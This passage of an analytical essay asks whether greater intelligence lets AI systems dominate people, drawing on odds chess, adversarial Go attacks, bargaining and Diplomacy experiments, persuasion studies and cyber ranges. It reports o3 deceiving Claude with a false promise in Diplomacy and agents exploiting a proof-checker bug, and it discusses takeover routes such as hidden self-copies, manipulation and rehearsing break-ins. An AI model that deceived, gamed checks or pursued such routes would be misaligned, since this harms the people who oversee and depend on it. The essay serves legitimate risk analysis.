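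A commitment can also provoke people who aren't part of it. Suppose Charles could bind himself to shoot Alice if Bob held his fire. Bob would accept, because he would then get the first shot at Charles and survive with probability 2/3 instead of 38%. If Charles made this offer after Alice had fired into the air, his own chance of survival would rise from 22% to 33%. But if Alice heard about it beforehand, she would have no reason to fire into the air and would shoot at Charles instead. His chance of survival would then be 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, or 22%, the same as without the deal.

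Coalitions among similar agents depend on members recognising each other. Adami and Hintze gave coercive players a tag that let them cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. Against players who always defect, the tagged players took over if they started with more than 20% of the population. Once their opponents could also recognise and cooperate with their own kind, the tagged players needed to start with more than 69%. Opponents could also learn to fake the tag. Recognising allies is an advantage, but it may last only until others learn to do the same.

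A very strong agent has more trouble finding allies among weaker ones, because the weaker agents have to consider what will happen after they win. Bob fires at Charles because he would rather face Alice afterward. A strong agent can still find allies if its partners expect to need each other for a long time, if they can protect themselves from it later, or if they underestimate it, as the Tlaxcalans may have underestimated the Spaniards.

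## Contests between AI systems and people, and between stronger and weaker AI systems

Chess tests the middle version more fairly than wars or careers do, because the lead and the handicap can both be fixed in advance. The stronger player can start with pieces missing, which is called giving odds, and both the missing pieces and the players' skill have numerical values.

### Chess with missing pieces

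Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess program that plays far better than any human. Its developers have made special versions for odds games, and people had played more than a million games against them by December 2025. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. International masters are typically rated about 2400 by FIDE, the international chess federation, and grandmasters 2500 or more.

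*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) provides the best evidence from slow games. In November 2025, 19 players at a Jerusalem chess club played Leela for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela started 31 of the 38 games without a rook. It won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5, even though it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so it did as well as a player rated 2321 would have done with a full set of pieces.

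Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a larger handicap in much faster games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 blitz games. Leela played without its queen and its opponent without one knight, a deficit at which a good player would normally resign. With three minutes each, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman added an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. He had practised by playing many one-minute games against the version that plays without a queen.

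The table shows roughly how strong a person must be to score 50% against Leela, according to the project's results and estimates.

| Leela's handicap | Type of game | Rating needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Slow | about 2600 |
| Rook | Slow | about 2400 |
| Two knights | Slow | about 2000 |
| Rook | Blitz | about 2900 |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz | about 2600 |
| Queen | Blitz | about 2400 |

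Hardly any human has ever had a chess rating of 2900, and even the best players lose heavily at blitz to the chess engine Leela when it starts a piece down. With Leela missing a knight, Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world, lost 8.5–0.5, and Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2. Nakamura expected to do much better when Leela started without a rook, but he lost that match too, 9.5–4.5, as Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

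The programmer Christopher Whittington objects that such games prove little, because people blunder when they have only a few minutes, and he asked for games of half an hour or more (Whittington, 2026, *Queen for Knight challenge*). Kaufman agreed in the same thread that Leela's rating would fall by several hundred points in those longer games. Results at slower speeds support this, although they are still impressive. Leela started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 of 18 games with 15 minutes per player (Leela Chess Zero, 2024, *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games*). In an eight-game match at a still slower speed, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five (post quoted in Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

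These figures show roughly how much skill makes up for a given loss of material. Players commonly count a knight as three points and a queen as nine. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimated that in online play, most of it fast, each point Leela gives up lowers its performance by about 70 Elo. The estimates for slow games imply a drop of about 200 Elo a point, since giving up a second knight lowers Leela's break-even rating from about 2600 to about 2000. The two-knight figure is partly a guess, and online ratings differ from FIDE's, but the same lead in skill clearly makes up for much less material when the weaker side has hours to think.

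Leela cannot win from such a bad position unless its opponent makes mistakes, so it keeps the game complicated until they occur. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook ahead beat it with an accuracy score below 97%, and some people lost with scores above 90%. In the queen-for-knight games, people who won needed more than 70 moves on average. People often reached an endgame a whole piece ahead and then failed to win it.

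General skill at chess was not enough to play well at large odds. When the developers first tried ordinary versions of Leela, its play got worse as they removed more pieces, and it seemed to evaluate positions as if the missing bishops were still on the board. They got better results by training new networks for the purpose. Mcgowan, who generated some of the training games, explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that in these games one side plays a piece down against a network that imitates human players. Leela therefore had hundreds of thousands of practice games against something like its future opponents.

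Even so, a person with enough extra material can beat Leela. One person who had played only about fifteen ordinary games of chess describes beating it within about ten attempts when it had no bishops or knights. His account appears under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which also gives reasons to think that the online statistics overstate the program's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing play on. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they would against a person. The Jerusalem tournament avoided most of these problems, so it is better evidence than the million online games.

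In chess, the middle version is true when the program starts without a rook against most masters, or without a knight against many grandmasters. The strong version is false, because an ordinary club player can beat the program with a big enough head start and enough time. Nobody knows how large a disadvantage an AI system would face if it tried to take power from a government. Governments can also do things that chess doesn't allow, such as switching the opponent off or bringing in reinforcements partway through.

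### Weak programs that beat strong Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a Go program that loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any professional. The program trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and learned only how to beat that opponent. With less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

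The attacking program wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late, although people can easily explain the danger to a novice. Letting KataGo search for longer helped somewhat, but it still lost 72% of the time when it examined ten million positions before each move. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs, and a human expert learned to win with it unaided.

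KataGo's developer soon added examples of the trick to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested whether this repair and two others would hold against attackers that could also keep learning:

- Against the version of KataGo from May 2024, which had trained on many such positions, a new attacker won 56% of games even when KataGo searched deeply. An earlier version also fell for a completely different trick, in which it gave away two stones for no reason.
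- The researchers put another copy through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to answer them. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games at a moderate level of search. It won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much, but the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% against a very deep search.
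- They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was to blame. It lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker.

Another group had more success with a mixed design. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that its network greatly reduced the original attacker's success rate, which had averaged 70%. But that attacker had not trained against the new network, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing compared with finding a new one. Over their nine rounds, attacking took 18 times as much computing as defending.

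A defender of the strong version of the claim could reasonably reply that KataGo is a narrow program with an odd blind spot, and that a system able to reason about its own defeats would not keep losing to the same trick. KataGo does not learn between games, whereas a person who had lost to the ring trick once would look out for it. This reply is weaker where a single defeat would be final, because the system would have no chance to learn from it.

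Both the Go attacker and the odds versions of Leela owed much of their success to practice against a copy or an imitation of the opponent. In a conflict between people and an AI system, people would often have more of this practice. A developer can run a system through the same situation thousands of times and see what it does. The system may have learned a great deal about human beings from their writing, but it can't practice against an exact copy of a particular government. If the system escaped and kept changing, its developers would lose much of this advantage.

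### Bargaining and alliances

Unlike a board game, trade has no fixed rules or single winner, and either side can leave if it dislikes the terms. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain with each other over real consumer products. The buyer's model had a budget, and the seller's model knew the wholesale cost. Stronger models generally got better prices. Weaker models also made costly mistakes, such as agreeing to prices above the buyer's budget.

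In a similar experiment, *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees. In some runs, part of the group had the stronger model, Opus, and the rest had a smaller one, Haiku. Opus got people prices that were two or three dollars better per item, when the median price was $12. People with Haiku rated their deals about as fair as the others did, so they apparently didn't notice that they were doing worse.

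These results differ from the bargaining experiment in which business students with higher test scores got no better price for tin. The gap in ability between two generations or sizes of language model is probably much larger than the gap between two business students, which may explain the difference. Getting a better price is far from dominance, since the other side agreed to the deal and keeps most of its money. But an agent that gained 20% on every trade could become rich over thousands of trades, especially if its partners never noticed.

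An agent's manner also affects how well it bargains. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained with each other in well over 100,000 negotiations. Agents with warm instructions did better on all the main measures, while domineering agents were especially good at taking a large share of the value. Good instructions can give this advantage to an ordinary agent as well as a clever one.

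The board game Diplomacy adds alliances. Seven players fight over a map of Europe, talk in private before each move, and can break any promise. In 2022 Meta entered its program Cicero in 40 online games against 82 people. Cicero averaged about 26% of the points, more than twice its opponents' average of 12%, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. So it was clearly better than most of them, but about three-quarters of the points went to other players. No messages during play suggested that its opponents knew they were facing a machine, so they had no special reason to unite against it.

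Cicero's strength came mainly from its moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had people play about two dozen further games with Cicero and studied both the messages and the results. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but was worse at deceiving and persuading.

Newer language models may have less trouble with deception. In 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every had language models play Diplomacy against each other. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when OpenAI's o3 organised the others against it. o3 persuaded Claude Opus 4 to join by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, then turned on Claude and won. As in the three-way duel, the player that looked strongest drew the attack, but here a capable player directed the attack and benefited from it. One game is little evidence of how often that happens.

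### Persuasion and forecasting

Language models can change people's minds, and larger models do it somewhat better. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with an extra 1.6 percentage points of opinion change. Training a model specifically to persuade made more difference, increasing opinion change by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The methods that worked best also made the models' claims less accurate.

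The pattern resembles odds chess, where special training succeeded where general skill had not. It also suggests that greater size alone brings modest returns. If a model shifts opinion by 10 points, a successor using a thousand times as much computing would shift it by about 15 points at the measured rate. A 15-point shift could easily decide a close election but would leave most people's views largely unchanged.

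*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Each persuader tried to steer someone taking a quiz towards a particular answer. Quiz takers followed the model's advice about 7.6 percentage points more often than the human persuaders' advice. The model was also more persuasive than the humans when promoting wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money.

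In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can do at such tasks, because so much depends on chance. If they are right, a large lead in intelligence would bring only a small lead in two abilities that are important for gaining power.

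The quiz experiment is some evidence against them on persuasion, since people who trusted the model's wrong answers lost money. But the stakes were small, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants in online research. A fair test would use professional salespeople or negotiators and ask people for something they really wanted to keep. The political experiments don't settle the question either, because changing your mind about a policy is not against your interests. The models in all these studies are also well behind current ones, so a poor result for them would be weak evidence about what AI can do now.

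ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. By extending the trend, the institute expected models to catch up in about November 2026, though its margin of error ran from December 2025 to January 2028.

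The forecasting half of the prediction still held on the October 2025 scores, but those scores are more than a year old. A tie would not refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor said only that AI would not be *meaningfully* better, and they had in mind teams of people with simple automated tools. If models' scores keep improving at the same pace after they draw level, people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor believed. If the scores instead flatten out just below those of superforecasters, chance does cap the value of intelligence in forecasting.

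### Computer security

AI capability has risen fastest in computer security, where it also bears most directly on power. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, although the institute had hardened the network and had not planted any way in. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

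This example shows how a gain in ability can turn constant failure into constant success. It is much weaker evidence about winning a contest, because the network had no active defenders to watch for intruders, shut them out or repair the damage. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. These conditions all favored the models, whereas in odds chess the stronger side starts at a disadvantage.

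*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency described these as the same kinds of attack as before, but faster, cheaper and more persistent. It believed good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

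The two findings are compatible. Many of the attackers were using cheap open models, weaker than those the institute tested, and criminals who want money have little reason to attack a well-protected company when they can attack a careless one. The agency's view therefore shows that ordinary precautions still stop most of today's attackers, but not that they would stop the strongest models. The institute's result suggests that a hardened network would not stop those models if nobody were watching it.

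Defenders can also use strong models to find and fix weaknesses first. If both sides have equally capable systems, the outcome depends on things like who moves first and how quickly companies install fixes. A lead in ability would matter most if an attacker had a model that no defender could match. To measure the effect of such a lead, the institute would need to repeat the test against a network defended by people and AI systems of various strengths.

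## Which limits on biological intelligence also apply to machines

Most cases in which intelligence failed to bring dominance involve animals or people, and some of the reasons are biological. A clever ape needs a lot of food, has few young and loses everything it has learned when it dies. A machine might escape such limits but still face others, such as the time it takes to run an experiment.

### Energy and reproduction

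Machines need far more energy than brains. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas one top-end AI chip can draw about 1,000, and a large model needs many chips. But an animal that uses more food for its brain has less for its offspring, while the owners of a data centre can buy more electricity as long as the work pays for it. The work is also getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Electricity therefore limits machines less than food limits brains, although machines still depend on power stations that people own and run.

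Slow breeding hardly limits machines. The largest-brained primates can barely increase their numbers even if none of them die, but an AI company can copy a trained model in the time it takes to move a file, and then needs only hardware to run the copy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, growing investment and more efficient programs together multiply the world's useful computing power about tenfold a year, which would allow ten times as many copies of a given model. That is much faster than any ape population can grow, but slower than rats with unlimited food, which would increase 64-fold in a year if they doubled every two months.

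Owners can also move existing chips from one job to another. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, each of whom needs years of training. If AI systems could do the research, Genewein and colleagues think a company could increase their number 20-fold within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

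The trade-off between quality and numbers still applies to machines. A large model uses more computing for each answer than a small one, so the owner of a fixed set of chips must choose between running a few copies of the large model and many of the small one. Ant colonies face a similar trade-off with their workers, but the owner of the chips can change the mix every hour.

### Death, communication and numbers

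The Polar Inuit lost the kayak when the people who knew how to build it died. Machines can avoid such losses because their owners can store exact copies of everything the machines have learned. In Henrich's model of technology, a population of any size can keep a skill if the copying loss, α, is zero. But exact copies do not vary, so β, which measures that variation, is also zero, and copying alone never improves the skill. Improvements have to come from new experience or deliberate experiment.

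Communication is faster between machines too. People share knowledge through speech and writing, whereas identical AI systems can directly combine the changes each makes to its internal numbers as it learns. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee and so need fewer layers of management.

Machines do not yet have all of this advantage. Today's models mostly stop learning when their training ends, so what one copy discovers in use does not reach the others unless someone writes it down or retrains them. Recordings of another system's actions can also mislead, because they may leave out information that system had when it acted.

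A thousand copies of one model are not necessarily as useful as a thousand different people. Human groups benefit from specialists who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far groups of copies can benefit in the same way. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that beats one copy of a Go program should beat them all. Bad methods can also spread quickly. Paglieri and colleagues had a group of AI agents prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon adopted the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

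Even with these drawbacks, a population of machines could combine advantages that animals mostly have separately, such as the large numbers of ants and the individual intelligence of apes. People have both to some extent, along with culture, but they need about two decades to raise and teach each new adult.

### Learning beyond the human record

AI systems learn much of human culture from the text they train on. The forum essay *Limits to Learning* argues that relying on this text also limits them, because intelligence can do little without data. It asks whether readers would prefer an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. The Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience within days, but it could generate unlimited data by playing against itself. A machine can't practise taking over the world in that way, so according to the essay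 it would have to try and fail, and people would notice the failures.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar possibility, which they call the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Isaac Newton, and think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but nobody alive before Newton could have done it either. The example shows how much any thinker depends on earlier discoveries, but not how much more a machine could learn from what people know now.

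In mathematics, at least, machines have gone beyond what people had worked out. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a well-known problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. But in mathematics, as in Go, a computer can check each step immediately. The essay's argument is most convincing where a machine has to act in the world and wait for the result. Even there, a machine could rehearse some parts of a takeover unnoticed, for example by practicing a break-in on a private copy of a company's software.

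However, the essay predicts a slower danger from groups, in which artificial agents running part of the economy could build up a culture of their own that people would find increasingly hard to reverse. The limit it describes therefore applies mainly to a single machine making a single attempt.

### The time that tests take

Theorists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964, but physicists detected it only in 2012, with the largest particle collider ever built. A far cleverer physicist in 1964 would still have needed the collider to detect the particle. Luuk (2026) uses this example in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* to argue that there is a limit to how much intelligence can speed up discovery, and presents a simple model of that limit.

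In the model, an agent makes progress by testing hypotheses, of which only a fraction *r* are useful. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of picking one at random. Its chance of testing a useful hypothesis is therefore

π = β + (1 − β)*r*

and one agent's speed advantage over another is the ratio of their chances.

Suppose an ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1, a superintelligence has a β of 0.9, and one hypothesis in twenty is useful. Their chances of picking a useful one are 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905, so the superintelligence works about 6.2 times as fast. If half of all hypotheses were useful, it would be only 1.7 times as fast, because random guesses would often succeed. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the advantage rises toward a limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

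Suppose a project needs ten successes, one after another, and each test takes a week. The ordinary researcher needs about 69 weeks and the superintelligence about 11. Even an agent that never chose badly would need 10. If five of the steps also require an approval that takes four weeks, both agents wait an extra 20 weeks, and the superintelligence goes from being 6.2 times as fast to 2.9 times as fast.

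Luuk also ran simulations in which some hypotheses become testable only after earlier ones succeed. The table shows the average time each agent took to make every improvement it could find. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. In the versions with approvals, ten important steps take 20 times as long as usual in the digital case and five times as long in the physical one.

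| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that approvals slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is true as a proportion of each agent's completion time, but misleading about a race between them. In the digital setting, approvals add 41 units to the superintelligent agent's completion time and 56 to the ordinary agent's, so the superintelligent agent's lead grows. Even if only the superintelligent agent had to wait for approvals, it would finish in 51.5 units, while the ordinary agent would take 90.3. Approvals give people more time to react, but in this model they do not change which agent finishes first.

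The ceiling of nine comes from the assumed abilities of the two agents. Nobody has measured β for human researchers, and it probably falls as problems get harder. If β were 0.001, the ceiling would be 900.

A more serious problem is that intelligence in the model affects only which hypothesis an agent tests. *You can't skip exploration* treats the quality of exploration as one of three factors in research output, along with the number of experiments and how much a researcher learns from each. If the superintelligence in the worked example also learned twice as much from every test, its advantage would be about 12, which is above the ceiling. Luuk acknowledges that a clever agent might invent faster tests, but answers that it would also have to verify them. Verification would only delay the benefit. The simulated agents also all end up with roughly the same discoveries, so the model cannot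 represent one that a less intelligent agent would never make.

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, such as some kinds of hacking. When tests run at computer speed and nothing requires approval, a superintelligent agent could have a large advantage and finish quickly.

### From better experiments to finished products

Luuk wants researchers to test the ceiling on real AI systems. They could give an AI system and human experts the same research problems and compare how much computing power their experiments use. If the AI system reached the same results with half the computing power, its advantage would be a factor of two, which would be consistent with a ceiling of nine.

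If later systems reached an advantage of twenty or thirty, it would mean that either the best experts make good choices less often than Luuk assumes or the systems are getting more out of each experiment. Either would undermine the idea of a low ceiling. But experiments run entirely on computers could not show that a machine would shorten a drug trial.

Faster work at one stage may also achieve little if the next stage is slow. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative rise reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But according to MIT Sloan, the extra code led to only 50% more projects and 30% more software releases.

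Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that both kinds of effort carry equal weight. The standard formula for output with this elasticity is then

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If AI effort rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. If AI effort grew without limit, output would still rise by only 26%.

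Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen moderately, but people were not using apps more than before, so the added output did not bring more influence over what people did.

These limits come from working with people and selling to them. A company in which machines did all the work would avoid the slow human steps, but it would still need customers and legal permission to operate.

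### Rivals and automated firms

An AI system that outperformed every human would still have to compete with other AI systems. The middle version of the claim requires a large lead, and if breakthroughs spread through the industry as quickly as LeCun expects, one system will seldom have such a lead over the next. But a short delay can matter when progress is fast. If every developer's useful computing power grew tenfold a year, a developer six months behind the leader would have only about a third as much.

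Rivalry between machines would not necessarily protect people, just as competition between logging companies has not protected gorillas. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, rather than one AI to outthink everybody. These firms could be evenly matched with one another and still drive out firms that employ people. Their owners could supply money and legal standing from the start, so the firms would not have to overcome great disadvantages. People might keep control as owners and lawmakers, as long as the firms did not gain too much influence over either group.

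### Why a dominant machine might trade

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that self-interest could restrain even a superintelligence that cares nothing for people. His example is a machine that wants zinc, which people own. If people can punish theft, the machine buys the zinc. If they cannot punish theft but can move to a rival machine's territory, the machine takes only a little so that they stay. If they have nowhere to go, the machine may still gain more by taxing them than by taking everything, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing.

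Suppose seizing everything brings the machine 100 units of zinc this year and 10 in each later year, while taxing brings 40 every year. If the machine values a unit received each year at 90% of one received the year before, taxing is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400 and seizing is worth 100 + (0.9 × 10)/(1 − 0.9) = 190. It will prefer taxing as long as it values a unit next year more than two-thirds as much as a unit this year. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. A machine with only one chance to take anything might pay people in advance if they would otherwise produce just enough for themselves. In his account, the worst outcome therefore occurs only if people can neither punish the machine nor leave, and the machine is impatient.

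The result depends heavily on how much the machine would get after seizing everything. If it could replace people with robots and get 50 units a year from the same mines, seizing them would be better no matter how patient it was. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the machine would gain by leaving zinc production to people, because its computing power would have more valuable uses. But this holds only while what people produce is worth more to the machine than the land and energy they use. American farms once had more than 20 million horses and mules, and farmers gave up most of them when tractors became the better investment.

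Thompson offers reasons to think that a dominant machine might treat people less badly than many writers fear. His argument does not count against dominance itself, because a machine that taxed people indefinitely would have lasting control over their resources.

### Whether people could keep a veto

Some critics of AI risk expect people to step in long before a machine could dominate them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People could refuse to build a dangerous system, to give it weapons or to automate the whole economy, and they could switch it off. The system would also depend on people for electricity and chips. Blake Richards and colleagues, who make this argument, think a superintelligence would therefore want to preserve humanity, which it would need much as people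 need the plants that produce their oxygen.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could still intervene once a superintelligence existed. They suggest that it could make money in financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. But they infer from its skill at persuasion and planning that it would probably find resources without human help, which partly assumes the point in dispute, that ability is enough to get those resources. Hidden copies would also need suitable hardware to run on, and large models need a lot of it.

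The argument about infrastructure applies even without superintelligence. If AI systems ran power grids, banks and communications, people would harm themselves by switching them off. People and machines could become equally dependent on each other, and people might hesitate to switch the machines off even if they still could.

Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in stopping before anyone builds such a system, but only if people recognise the danger in time and competing developers all hold back. They point out that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The economic benefits of AI were still limited then, so they expect restraint to be even harder when the stakes are higher. The failure of a voluntary appeal is only weak evidence that a law would fail, though, because a government can compel companies that would not stop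 by themselves.
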